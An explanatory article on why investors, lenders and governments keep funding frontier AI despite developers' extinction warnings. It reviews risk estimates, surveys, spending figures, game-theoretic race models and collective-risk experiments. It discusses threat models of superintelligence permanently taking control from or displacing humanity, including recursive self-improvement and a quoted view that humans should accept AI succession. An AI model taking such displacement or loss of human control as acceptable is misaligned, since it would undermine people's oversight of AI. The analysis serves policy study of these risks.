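# Why AI development keeps being funded despite warnings that it could displace humanity

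## The warnings, the money and five possible explanations

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among them, and they are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Several of their leaders have warned for years that superintelligence could displace humanity, either through human extinction or through the permanent loss of human control over the future. In 2023 the chief executives of all three companies agreed that extinction from AI belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*. Investors, lenders, governments and customers have still kept paying growing amounts for the work.

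On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His post about this contradiction drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

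Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that in the same post, Hubinger said he considers the risk from today's models low but worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.

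Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people asking, in one form or another, why anyone was still building AI. Coxon had already written that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but trusted no one else to act responsibly and so felt they had to build it first. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, blamed commercial incentives and the belief in a race against less responsible developers. Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed a slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). These accounts come from people explaining their own conduct or their colleagues', and it is more comfortable for them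 to cite a race than to say they are paid to do the work.

Many readers decided that the warnings were insincere and were meant as publicity, as a bid for rules that would shut out smaller rivals, or as a way to raise the price of Anthropic's coming share sale. But marketing cannot explain warnings from people with nothing to sell, so the continued funding still needs explaining. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives counterexamples in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about it full-time. Coxon quit two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep), as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Some statements from frontier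 developers may still be self-interested. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites people to be suspicious of her own words because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

### What an extinction estimate is

Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Amodei told Axios that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a figure he finds "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) include higher figures of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google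 DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

Each of these is an extinction estimate, often called p(doom), which is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is a personal judgment. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting earlier fires, but there are no earlier superintelligences to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and cautions that no "objective" probability is available.

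The figures are also estimates of different things. Irving's has no deadline, and Williams's assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore accept Williams's figure and still give a much lower unconditional estimate.

The latest large survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. It surveyed them in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, also describes its limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about one in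 ten people replied, which left 1,580 usable respondents. Staff of frontier developers are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at these conferences.

The survey's results also depend on how the questions are worded. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 round, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across different wordings. The framing of the questions was one of the complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

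Researchers who accept the risk disagree about what to do. In the 2024 round, 34% said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Someone can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about something else. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a newer poll, from October 2026, in which 30% of researchers called it very plausible that self-improving AI becomes a major risk to humanity within five years, but the poll covered only 103 people.

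Forecasters who had to be more specific gave lower numbers. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within a five-year period. The median AI expert said 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, said 0.1% and 2.4%. The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses. Their median for 2100 was 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

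These figures conflict with the AI Impacts survey less than they seem to, because the two count different outcomes. Only the survey counts a permanent loss of human control in which everyone lives, and only the panel counts a plague that kills a tenth of humanity before the rest recover.

Some people reject the warnings. Andrew Ng, a veteran computer scientist, once compared the fear of extinction to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, expects bottlenecks on intelligence that "will take years to solve" and doubts that an explosion of self-improvement is as real as its believers think. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* reports both views and notes that Replit uses Anthropic's models, so Masad buys from a company whose fear he does not share. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going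 to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

### Who pays

Most of the visible money passes through four companies. According to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They spent most of it on data centres and chips.

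Until recently these companies could fund their investment from their own profits. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined $36.4 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. A year later the figure was minus $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Of the four companies, only Microsoft still took in more than it spent. Outside investors cover the gap, which may grow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. Share buyers have also backed SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which went public in June and budgeted $88.1 billion of investment for the year.

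| Who pays | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Planned capital spending in 2026, four companies | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Lenders | Investment-grade bonds, five companies, January–September 2026 | $218 billion | LaC News24 |
| Buyers of shares and other new securities | Sales planned by Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta | $85 billion and $95 billion | Finance.ua |
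| Customers | Amazon's cloud sales, third quarter of 2026 | $46 billion | Finance.ua |
| Governments | Separate contracts, such as the Pentagon's with Google DeepMind | No combined figure | NDTV |

The rows cannot be added to give a total because they overlap. For example, money that Alphabet borrows in one row is spent in another. Not all of the money goes to frontier AI, since Amazon's cloud customers also rent ordinary storage, and a data centre can process a bank's payroll as well as train AI models.

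### Externalities and collective action

An externality is a cost that falls on people who did not make the decision that caused it and are not compensated. A shop that takes deliveries at five in the morning, for example, saves money while its neighbours lose sleep. AI experts see something similar in their own field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for dealing with the risks.

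Now suppose the shops on that street start opening on Sundays. Any shop that opens takes customers from those that stay shut. Soon they all open, and they sell in seven days roughly what they used to sell in six, but nobody gets a day off. This is a collective action problem, in which each party either does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, or dares not stop alone, even though all would be better off if they all stopped.

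A common rule is a limit on development that binds every frontier AI developer at once, much as a town bylaw might close every shop on Sundays. Unilateral restraint is when one developer or country slows down while its rivals remain free not to, like a baker who closes on Sundays while the baker opposite stays open. Either could be used for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

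Opinions differ on how closely AI resembles the shopping street. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a common rule as the only way out, because halting the race would take coordination among all relevant companies and governments. Irving disagrees. According to SMARTmania, he thinks the companies overstate how far this is purely a coordination problem and could simply stop.

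### Five explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is disbelief. The people who pay think the risk isn't real, or is too small to affect what they do with their money. If disbelief were the main cause, they would give low estimates of extinction risk even in private, and those who changed their minds would stop paying. Asset prices would not reflect the danger, and the warnings in a prospectus (the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public) would read like routine legal language. Disbelief fits customers like Masad, but it fits the developers badly if Marks is right that more senior employees are generally more worried.

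The acceptance explanation is that people believe the risk is real and judge it worth taking. Amodei speaks of a world without poverty or disease, and Musk of a "universal high income". Someone who reasons this way should be able to say roughly how much risk the benefits justify, and should want to stop if the danger rose above that level. They should also want to continue even if every rival stopped, which most clearly distinguishes them from someone who feels trapped in a race. A few people accept displacement itself. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, has said that "we should not resist succession" by AI, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*.

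The explanation of private gain with shared loss is that AI risk is an externality, though extinction differs from the textbook case because the investor dies too. But an investor who dies along with everyone else bears only about one eight-billionth of the loss of life, and keeps all the profit until then. If this explanation is right, people with a larger financial stake should be more supportive of continuing, and laws that made developers or their backers pay for the risks they create should slow them down. People who give up a stake should also speak more freely. Coxon's case supports that last prediction only weakly, because the employees who were already most worried may be the most likely to leave.

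If competition drives the work, we would expect developers to say they would slow down if the others did, and to do so once a common rule exists. Unilateral restraint would be rare and short-lived, and a developer with a safe lead would ease off. Competition is hard to separate from private gain, because winning is profitable. In 2017 Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, outlined a plan for a coalition of AI companies to avert an arms race. In a New Yorker interview that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

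Weak public control means that the bodies that could impose a common rule have not done so. If this explanation is right, most voters will keep favouring limits without getting a law, officials will acknowledge the danger without acting on it, and policy will follow the industry's wishes more closely than the voters'. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that, shortly before Coxon resigned, the US government urged technology ministers from the G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation, at a gathering that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman attended. This fits weak public control, but officials who doubted the risk, or feared losing to China, might have done the same.

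Several of these explanations can hold at once, and some are incomplete without others. Competition may explain why no developer stops alone, but only weak public control explains why no common rule stops them all. The reasons can also differ between groups, as Coxon thought they did between OpenAI and Anthropic. Some funders may not need to consider the risk at all. A pension fund that buys an Alphabet bond has to judge whether Alphabet will repay, and can do that without considering superintelligence.

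## Models and laboratory games of competition under shared danger

Competition can explain continued AI development only if fear of disaster is too weak to stop it. One might expect that fear to hold developers back, since a developer that races towards superintelligence risks the lives of its own staff and shareholders along with everyone else's. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can test whether it would be enough to stop them. The players in the models below all accept that the danger is real and put a number on it, so if they still race, disbelief is not the reason. The models can show that competition would be enough to make people who accept the danger race, but knowing whether real developers race for that reason requires evidence about their conduct.

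### Two developers and one disaster

As an illustration, suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both go slowly, the risk of disaster is 5% and each has an even chance of the prize, so each expects 95% of 50, or 47.5. If one races while the other goes slowly, the risk rises to 20%, and the racer has a 90% chance of winning if there is no disaster. The racer then expects 80% of 90, or 72, and the other expects 80% of 10, or 8. If both race, the risk is 35% and the odds are even again, so each expects 65% of 50, or 32.5.

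Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other paces, racing brings 72 instead of 47.5, and if the other races, it brings 32.5 instead of 8. So both race and get 32.5 each, although they would each get 47.5 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would get off more lightly if neither confessed. Promising each other to pace does not help, because each developer gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain that the other will keep theirs.

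If racing is more dangerous, with a 50% risk when one developer races and 60% when both do, a lone racer expects 45, its rival 5, and two racers 20 each.

| A developer's choice | Risk 20% or 35%, rival paces | Risk 20% or 35%, rival races | Risk 50% or 60%, rival paces | Risk 50% or 60%, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 47.5 | 8 | 47.5 | 5 |
| Race | 72 | 32.5 | 45 | 20 |

If its rival paces, a developer now gets a higher payoff from pacing (47.5) than from racing (45), but if its rival races, it still does better by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while each could catch a hare alone. Mutual pacing is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by changing course on its own, but mutual racing is one too.

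Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on how much the developers trust each other. A developer in the stag hunt gains only 2.5 by pacing alongside a rival that paces, and loses 15 by pacing against one that races. It should therefore pace only if it thinks its rival is at least 86% likely to pace, so even modest doubt is enough to start a race that both would prefer to avoid.

Restraint becomes the better choice when a developer's own racing adds enough to the danger. The level of danger does not by itself turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the risk were 60% whatever the developers did, every payoff would shrink in the same proportion and racing would still yield more than pacing, by 36 to 20 against a pacer and by 20 to 4 against a racer.

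The example also counts only the prize, so it treats losing the contest and dying as equally bad for the people running a developer. In the original dilemma, each decision to race adds 15 percentage points to the risk. If developers also valued survival, at more than about 163, or 1.6 times the whole prize, they would pace whatever their rivals did. Plenty of people value their lives more than that. The dilemma therefore arises only if developers treat the disaster mainly as a business loss, or think their own racing adds little to a danger that exists anyway.

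### The first race model

Most later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

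Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case out of n (the number of teams) in which the team would have won anyway. It stops trimming where the gain equals the loss, at

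s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 1, two fully hostile teams each settle for a safety level of one half, which leaves an even chance of disaster. Five such teams go down to one fifth, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If two teams are only half as hostile, they take every precaution.

Disaster generally becomes more likely as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two fully hostile teams and μ at 2, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that can see a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues had not expected this result, which counts against the hope that openness about progress will calm a race.

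Teams in this model choose how careful to be but have no option to stop. Their loss from a disaster is also capped at the value of the AI they hoped for, so extinction is at worst as bad for them as a hated rival winning. Because the model doesn't represent time, it can't be used to estimate how much time a common rule would gain.

### How much a common rule would slow development

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts the calendar in. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows developers through a "takeoff period". It starts when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The danger at any moment is

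λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here λ is the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and it accumulates month by month. The term k(F) × dF/dt is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, so it grows with the pace of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. On Gan's numbers, a year of safety research at the usual rate reduces the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of about 11%.

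Delay can help because researchers know more by the time each dangerous stage arrives, but it can also hurt because everyone spends longer living with each stage. If researchers learned nothing about safety in the meantime, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Gan assumes that they learn a good deal, and he places three quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability scale, which a full-speed race crosses in its last three months.

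In one model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three. If they survive, each keeps the value of its own business, and one also wins a prize worth half of the industry's total value. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins the prize 55% of the time.

How large a cut in danger would persuade them to accept one more month of delay? Under a common rule all three slow down together, so nobody's odds of the prize change. They only have to set the whole cut in danger against the cost of waiting, and a cut of 0.25% in the total hazard is enough. A developer that slows down alone makes all three safer but collects only a third of the benefit, which raises the hurdle to 0.75%. It also hands its rivals a better chance of the prize, and that adds another 7.5%. In symbols,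 with N developers, a monthly cost of waiting r, a prize share π and a sensitivity to head starts κ, the racing hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The table gives the consequences.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
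| Three developers choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The companies face a collective action problem. If they could bind each other, they would pick the common rule in the table purely to protect their own stakes. By Gan's payoff formula, each company's expected value is about three times as high under that rule as in the race. A rule that could delay progress by only a year would do much less good, because most of the benefit comes from years of extra safety research.

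Gan removes one force at a time to estimate how much of the gap is due to competition and how much to private gain with shared loss. The two are hard to separate, even in a model where every quantity is known, because the result depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest for first place first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points that the common rule removes, or 91%. If developers first start to count all the danger they cause, the probability drops to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that bears a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

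The most quoted of these figures are inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until three developers choose to spend half their computing power on research. Because the model was set up to produce a race, it is no evidence that real developers race to come first. Gan does establish that if the danger is that large and developers still go that fast, impatience and uncounted danger don't fully explain their speed.

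If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the uncounted danger matters more. Below about 12%, impatience and uncounted danger are enough to push developers past the assumed speed without any contest. The median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10%, close to that limit, but would presumably give a higher figure for a full-speed takeoff.

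Even the common rule is based only on the companies' interests. It leaves out the lives of people who own no part of them and the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner. Counting the lives would tighten the rule and counting the benefits would loosen it, so a rule made on behalf of everyone could be stricter or looser than 69 months.

Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one developer alone drops to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the business, the rivals might respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

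Holding back still cuts the chance of a catastrophe by eighteen percentage points, a very large reduction that a person who cared about everyone would choose. But the company's chance of the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and by Gan's formula its expected payoff drops by roughly a fifth, even after counting its better odds of survival. Because a catastrophe would harm everyone, most of the benefit of the company's restraint goes to others.

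A pledge by all three to keep to the common pace would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it. By this reasoning, the September 2026 endorsements of a slowdown will have little effect until something enforces them. The White House Accord of the same month roughly calls for extra safety work without a speed limit, but developers would offset part of the benefit by putting more of their computing power into research. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing developers would raise their research share to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%.

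Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so nobody would have a reason to hurry. This is compatible with the warning of Armstrong and colleagues about information, because teams in their model learn only how close a rival is and don't receive its discoveries. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some work, and developers abroad would read what they published.

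### Whether shared danger can stop a race

Gan's developers slow down somewhat when the danger grows. David Tan, a finance scholar, argues that in a race to deploy the first human-level general AI the size of the danger makes no difference at all. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals who could each deploy such a system now. V is what the AI is worth to the winner if it is safe, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of ruin to each side, and I the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

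deploy first: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

wait while the rival deploys: −(1 − π) × D

The expected loss from ruin is the same whether a player deploys first or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the AI is worth 30, the chance that it is safe is 80%, ruin means a loss of 200, and the investment costs 10. Deploying first then has an expected payoff of −26 and waiting has one of −40, so a rational player deploys despite expecting a loss.

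With these numbers, a player prefers to go first if the AI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is worth its risks only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss from ruin is 400 instead of 200, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 112.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players deploy against their own interest. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first normally survives, so the prospect of ruin discourages only the strike.

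The pressure to deploy grows if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a developer believes that its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. It would then lose 60 by waiting but only 50 by deploying even a worthless AI, so it would deploy just to forestall its rival. The more it fears ruin, the more it hurries. Coxon described this reasoning among his colleagues at Anthropic. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race either, and might speed it up.

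Tan proposes changing the payoffs. One way is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be about 44% in the example. Another is to require anyone who deploys a system to post a deposit beforehand, which they forfeit if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from global ruin. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, though a smaller deposit would still help.

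Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), mostly philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, take the opposite view. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they argue that stopping work on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their game, two states each choose to race or to pause. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a state that races wins, and none if a state that pauses wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe, where C may be larger than 1.

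The model's formulas give two turning points for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. When the harm from catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of victory, both states race. From 1.6 to 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to pause only if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each state does best to pause even if the other races. More uncertainty about whether the technology will work lowers the turning points to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is ahead, there can also be a middle range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

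These thresholds are low if the catastrophe is extinction. A government that valued its people's survival ten times as much as supremacy over a rival would pause unconditionally. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are moving in this direction. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes, none of which involved a state pausing.

The two papers differ in what they assume happens to the danger when a player holds back. Tan assumes that it stays the same, because the rival deploys anyway and its system is just as likely to fail. Roussel and colleagues assume that it depends on how careful the winner was, so a state that pauses makes the world safer whenever it still wins. The same assumption matters in the two-developer example, which remains a prisoner's dilemma if nobody can influence the 60% risk but can become a stag hunt if a developer's own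 racing creates the risk.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. Tan compares going first with going second and leaves out the case where neither side deploys. If neither side lost anything by waiting together, both would get zero, which is better than −26, and mutual restraint would be stable. Tan answers that the race is already under way, so the rival's advance is a given. He contrasts this with earlier work by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which players choose before the race begins and can settle on cooperation if the danger is large enough. But he also accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was far from ready would go back to weighing the risk of ruin. The "suicide region" is therefore a trap for players who already expect each other to deploy, and people disagree about whether governments and companies are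 in that position.

Roussel and colleagues end the game when the first superintelligence appears. They acknowledge that in reality the loser might go on to build a reckless one of its own. A careful victory would then add less safety than it does in the game. A state that "pauses" while an equal rival races still wins the contest 18% of the time, so pausing here must mean working slowly and carefully rather than stopping.

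Gan's three companies fall between these positions, since one company's restraint lowers the danger, but by much less than a common rule would. Another recent model, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, does not fully support either paper. According to Gan, they find that two firms race forever if the risk is low but cannot if it is high, and that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

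### Laboratory groups facing a shared loss

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models predict. The closest ones come from research on climate change, where groups must pay to avert a loss that would hit every member. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each student in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew from the start. Five of ten groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

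The groups at 10% took a reasonable risk. A student who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, while one who paid a fair share kept €20. To an outsider, their choice looked the same as a failure to cooperate. The groups at 90% had a strong reason to pay, but half still missed the target. A 10% chance of extinction is far more serious than a 10% chance of losing pocket money, but the experiment shows that a group that does nothing about a shared danger may have judged it tolerable.

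Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when nobody knows where the danger begins. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 in reserve, so that nobody could lose their own money. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

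When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. These included all ten groups that were uncertain about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20. When the number of chips required could be anything from 100 to 200, all 20 groups suffered the loss, and most had bought so few chips that the loss was certain.

The payoffs explain the collapse. With a known threshold of 150 and everyone buying 15 chips, a student who holds back five expensive chips saves €5 but causes everyone, including herself, to lose €15. She does better to cooperate if the others do, which makes the game a stag hunt. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the €0.05 that every chip pays, but the chip costs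 her €1. The group as a whole receives €2 from the chip, so everyone would gain if everyone bought more. Uncertainty therefore turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by leaving the buying to the others.

These groups failed even though their members could communicate. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average proposal was 166 chips and pledges totaled 158 on average, but the groups bought only 77. Four in five students bought less than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those who knew the threshold bought at least as much as they had pledged.

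Later experiments varied the amount of uncertainty about the threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, cooperation returned only when the range of possible thresholds became very narrow. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning halfway through the game could help groups avoid the loss if they had started out uncertain about the threshold. At the University of Western Australia, 240 participants played ten rounds in groups of six, with $40 each. Anyone whose group fell short of the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money.

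| Experiment | What the players knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg, 2012 | Exactly 150 chips | 18 of 20 |
| Magdeburg, 2012 | Between 100 and 200 chips | 0 of 20 |
| Follow-up | Between 140 and 160 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Follow-up | Between 145 and 155 chips | 4 of 10 |
| Western Australia, 2025 | Exactly $120 | 9 of 10 |
| Western Australia, 2025 | Between $0 and $240 | 3 of 10 |
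| Western Australia, 2025 | As above, narrowed halfway to $84–156 | 4 of 10 |
| Western Australia, 2025 | As above, narrowed halfway to $108–132 | 7 of 10 |

The Australian figures count the groups that paid in at least $120, the middle of each range. Each row has ten groups, so the improvement from three to seven could be chance, but Hurlstone and colleagues found that the narrow warning reliably raised contributions.

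AI developers are in the version of the game where the threshold is uncertain. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control, and each developer can hope that its next model falls short of it. Students in Magdeburg could not cooperate without knowing the threshold to within a few per cent, which suggests that an agreement among developers to stop at a "dangerous" level has poor prospects, at least if only fear of that level holds it together.

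It is unclear how well students playing for the price of a meal represent companies and states. Barrett and Dannenberg did not mention the climate in their instructions, so their results should apply to any problem with the same structure. AI development differs somewhat, because none of these games offers a prize for coming first. They test whether a shared danger can make people pay for safety when they are not competing with each other, and rivalry would presumably make that harder.

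Other differences make cooperation easier for the companies than for the students. There are only a few frontier developers, they deal with each other year after year, and they or their governments could sign agreements that courts or treaties enforce. The students had one decision or ten rounds, and no way to punish a broken pledge. Larger stakes could make cooperation either more or less likely, and no one has run the experiment with billions of dollars or with lives at stake.

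Chief executives and heads of government also decide on behalf of other people, who can remove them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) added this arrangement to the climate game with 630 students, some of whom chose representatives to play for them and could vote them out. The students tended to pick representatives who pressed the other side into paying. The success rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to what governments or companies would achieve. The effect of an unknown threshold is better supported, since it follows from the incentives and appeared in experiments in Germany and Australia.

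Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that if fear of crossing a threshold cannot keep countries in a climate agreement, the agreement has to give them another reason to stay. They point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. It restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so each country gained by joining once enough others had.

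## Economic calculations of how much risk is worth taking

A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still want its development to continue, if the benefits are large enough. Economists have calculated how much risk such a person could reasonably take, and their answers range from about 0.001% to 97%. Acceptance of the risk can explain continued funding only if the acceptable level is in the upper part of that range, because many people close to AI development put the risk at 10% or more.

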